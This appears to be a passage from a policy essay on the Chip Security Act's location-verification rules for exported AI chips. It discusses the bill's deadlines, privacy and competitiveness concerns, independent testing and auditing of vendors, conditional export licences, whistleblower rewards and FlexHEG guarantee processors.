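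Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The May 2025 version would have required the first mechanisms within 180 days, but the later text allows a year. Better mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the Act becomes law, because Commerce would have two years to finish its review and another two to act on it.

The March version that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to make companies report chips that a mechanism couldn't account for. Under the June amendment, the rule "may" include that duty. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't have to. Without the reports and the record, people outside the company might not know how many chips were unaccounted for.

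A vendor that dislikes a mandate can also lobby to change it. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American buyers priority for AI chips. Nvidia and the White House helped get the measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

### Security, privacy and competitiveness

Nvidia's objection that remote off-switches would help hackers has largely shaped the bill. The June amendment bars Commerce from using the Act to require a kill switch, geofencing, or anything else that limits what a chip can do or seriously weakens its security. It also rules out mandatory location checks that require physical changes to the hardware. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found similar limits in an earlier draft, which postponed more intrusive measures until after a feasibility study.

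These limits reduce the harm that a flaw could do, but they leave a smuggled chip fully usable. The government would have to respond by investigating the customer, refusing further sales or finding the chip. Those responses could deter a neocloud that needs more chips next year, but they would do little against a front company that plans to disappear after one order.

Trade associations argue that the technology needs testing at global scale before the government makes it compulsory. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the test. It also points to the H100 prototypes and to the temperature and power data that AI chips already send out.

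The prototype is a good answer to doubts about whether the software can run at all. But cooperative researchers ran it, so it is little evidence of how well the software would work against an owner who wants to deceive it. Commerce could use its power to vary the rules to start with one region where the risk of smuggling is high, then learn from the failures there before extending the requirement.

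The privacy objection is strongest against a central record of every chip's location and user. Foreign governments may see such a record as intelligence, and a thief would find it valuable. The amendment tells Commerce to explain how the rules fit with foreign privacy laws and laws that keep data within a country, and to prioritize confidentiality when strengthening the mechanisms. Commerce could reduce the risk by storing only whether each chip passed its check and making exact locations available only after a failure. CAIS Action Fund points out that audits could cover sites cut off from the internet.

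In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave the chip measures out, arguing that they would harm the American industry. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to the three bills as a threat to global supply chains. One of the bills concerns chipmaking equipment rather than chips.

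The rule would cover AMD as well as Nvidia, so the main risk to sales comes from foreign chips. The June amendment lets Commerce waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness. Commerce would have to find that the requirements conflict with national security and that its other export powers had not dealt with the competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed figures. These conditions are demanding, but chipmakers would hold much of the evidence about lost customers and would have a strong incentive to present it in a way that counts against the rule.

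### Tests that the vendor doesn't control

Volkswagen showed that a company can build a product that complies with a rule only while being tested. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure pollution from three diesel cars on American roads. Regulators usually tested cars in laboratories, on rollers, following a fixed pattern of speeds. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

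Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and ran the pollution controls properly only during those tests. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that did not fix the problem. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel models. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

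The road tests cost less than $100,000, and the researchers were not looking for fraud. They exposed it because they measured the cars in a way Volkswagen hadn't prepared for. The regulators could act on the result because Volkswagen needed their permission to sell the next year's cars.

A chipmaker could also undermine a location check through neglect, by building one that works in a laboratory and with honest customers, then ignoring how it performs elsewhere. Testers could detect this by buying servers through ordinary resellers, moving some, with the government's permission, to a place where they shouldn't be, and waiting to see whether anyone reported them. If the system flagged all 20 moved chips, it would probably be catching most careless smugglers, because a system that caught only 86% of such chips would have less than a 5% chance of flagging all 20. The vendor must not know which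 servers belong to the testers, or it could watch them more closely than the rest.

To learn how the check handles a smuggler who tampers with it, the government could give skilled attackers some chips, several months and a prize for success. It could then set a deadline for the vendor to fix the flaws the attackers found. Such tests would also show whether the check still worked years after the sale, which approval at launch can't reveal.

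Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, vendors choose and pay the testing laboratory, so a laboratory known for strictness may lose business. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson described how they used simple tools to defeat the tamper protection on two widely used card-payment terminals that had passed the industry's security evaluations. FIPS, the model that O'Gara and colleagues suggest for auditing AI chips, also lets vendors choose and pay the laboratory, although the government reviews the results.

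Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide stronger evidence. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For about half the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

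Commerce could copy this by charging chipmakers a fee and assigning the laboratories itself. But the Gujarat auditors had an easier task, because they measured pollution with an established method. Two good laboratories could disagree about how hard a chip is to tamper with, so a recheck would be less conclusive.

### Paying for locks that hold

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed easier export licences for chips with verified safeguards. A vendor would then gain sales from a working lock. If the Commerce Department could suspend the licences when the lock failed, the vendor would also lose sales, much as Volkswagen stood to lose its next year of diesel sales.

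Suppose such licences open a market worth $3 billion a quarter in profit to Nvidia when chips are plentiful, so that losing them for a year would cost $12 billion. On the earlier figures, half of the estimated smuggling would bring in about $5 billion a year, so Nvidia would do better by defending the lock if it thought the chance of suspension was above about 42%. During a shortage the licences would be worth little, but so would the extra orders from smugglers. The licences are therefore worth more when smuggling would bring in more, whereas a fixed fine stays the same.

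The threat of suspended licences would work only if Nvidia believed Commerce would carry it out. Officials might hesitate, particularly if the government collected a share of each sale, as it has with the H200. A published rule could make suspension harder to avoid, for example by pausing licences automatically if testers found that more than a set share of chips had gone missing. Nvidia would then have more reason to hide a break in the lock, so the testers would need their own access to the chips.

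Conditional licences also make a lock's failure more harmful to the public. Where the government bans sales to a country, a failure affects only smuggled chips, but where it allows sales because of the lock, a failure affects every licensed chip in the country. Conditional licences are safest where officials would have allowed most of the sales anyway.

Congress may leave little room for such a bargain with China. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills that Scott approved, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, regardless of their safeguards. There is more room with other countries. The June version of the Chip Security Act would require Commerce to include in its first report any recommendations for loosening country limits on chips that carry a mechanism.

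The government can also reward people who report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would create a similar programme for export violations. A 10% reward on the $480 million fine in the earlier example would be $48 million. A salesperson's commission on the order would be far smaller, so someone who helped to arrange the sale could earn more by reporting it.

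Rewards seem to increase reporting. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds studied in US health care, where whistleblowers can often share the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap is large. A reward would not directly increase Nvidia's own stake, but it would make a fine, or any other penalty that depends on somebody finding out, more likely.

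### Giving the lock to someone else

If a vendor has too little reason to defend a lock, another organisation could design and maintain it, as central banks did with the banknote detection in Photoshop. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described a more ambitious version for AI chips, called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A separate guarantee processor would monitor the instructions and data going through the AI chip and check that they followed agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would detect tampering and could disable the equipment.

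The designers want outsiders to be able to inspect the guarantee processor's design, and they want its rules to be changeable without replacing the hardware. An open design would make a sham lock much harder to hide, although inspectors would still need to take apart samples to check that the factory had followed the published design. A company that sold only guarantee processors would lose its whole business if customers and governments stopped trusting them, so it would have a much larger stake in that trust than Nvidia has.

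The contract would have to make the supplier pay for replacing broken locks, though. NDS earned money from replacing DirecTV's cards when pirates broke them, until the 2004 contract made NDS bear the cost. A government buying guarantee processors could include such a term from the start. The government would also need the AI chipmaker's cooperation, because the guarantee processor has to connect to the chip's fastest data links. Nvidia could comply with little effort by providing a slow or poorly documented connection, then blame the supplier when customers complained.

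The June version of the Chip Security Act bars requirements for physical changes to hardware, so it could not compel chipmakers to adopt FlexHEG for location checks. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, verified before the chip could connect. An owner whose chips need a licence to work would have far more reason to attack the lock than one whose chips only report their location. Whoever maintained the lock would have to keep paying for repairs for as long as the chips were worth running.
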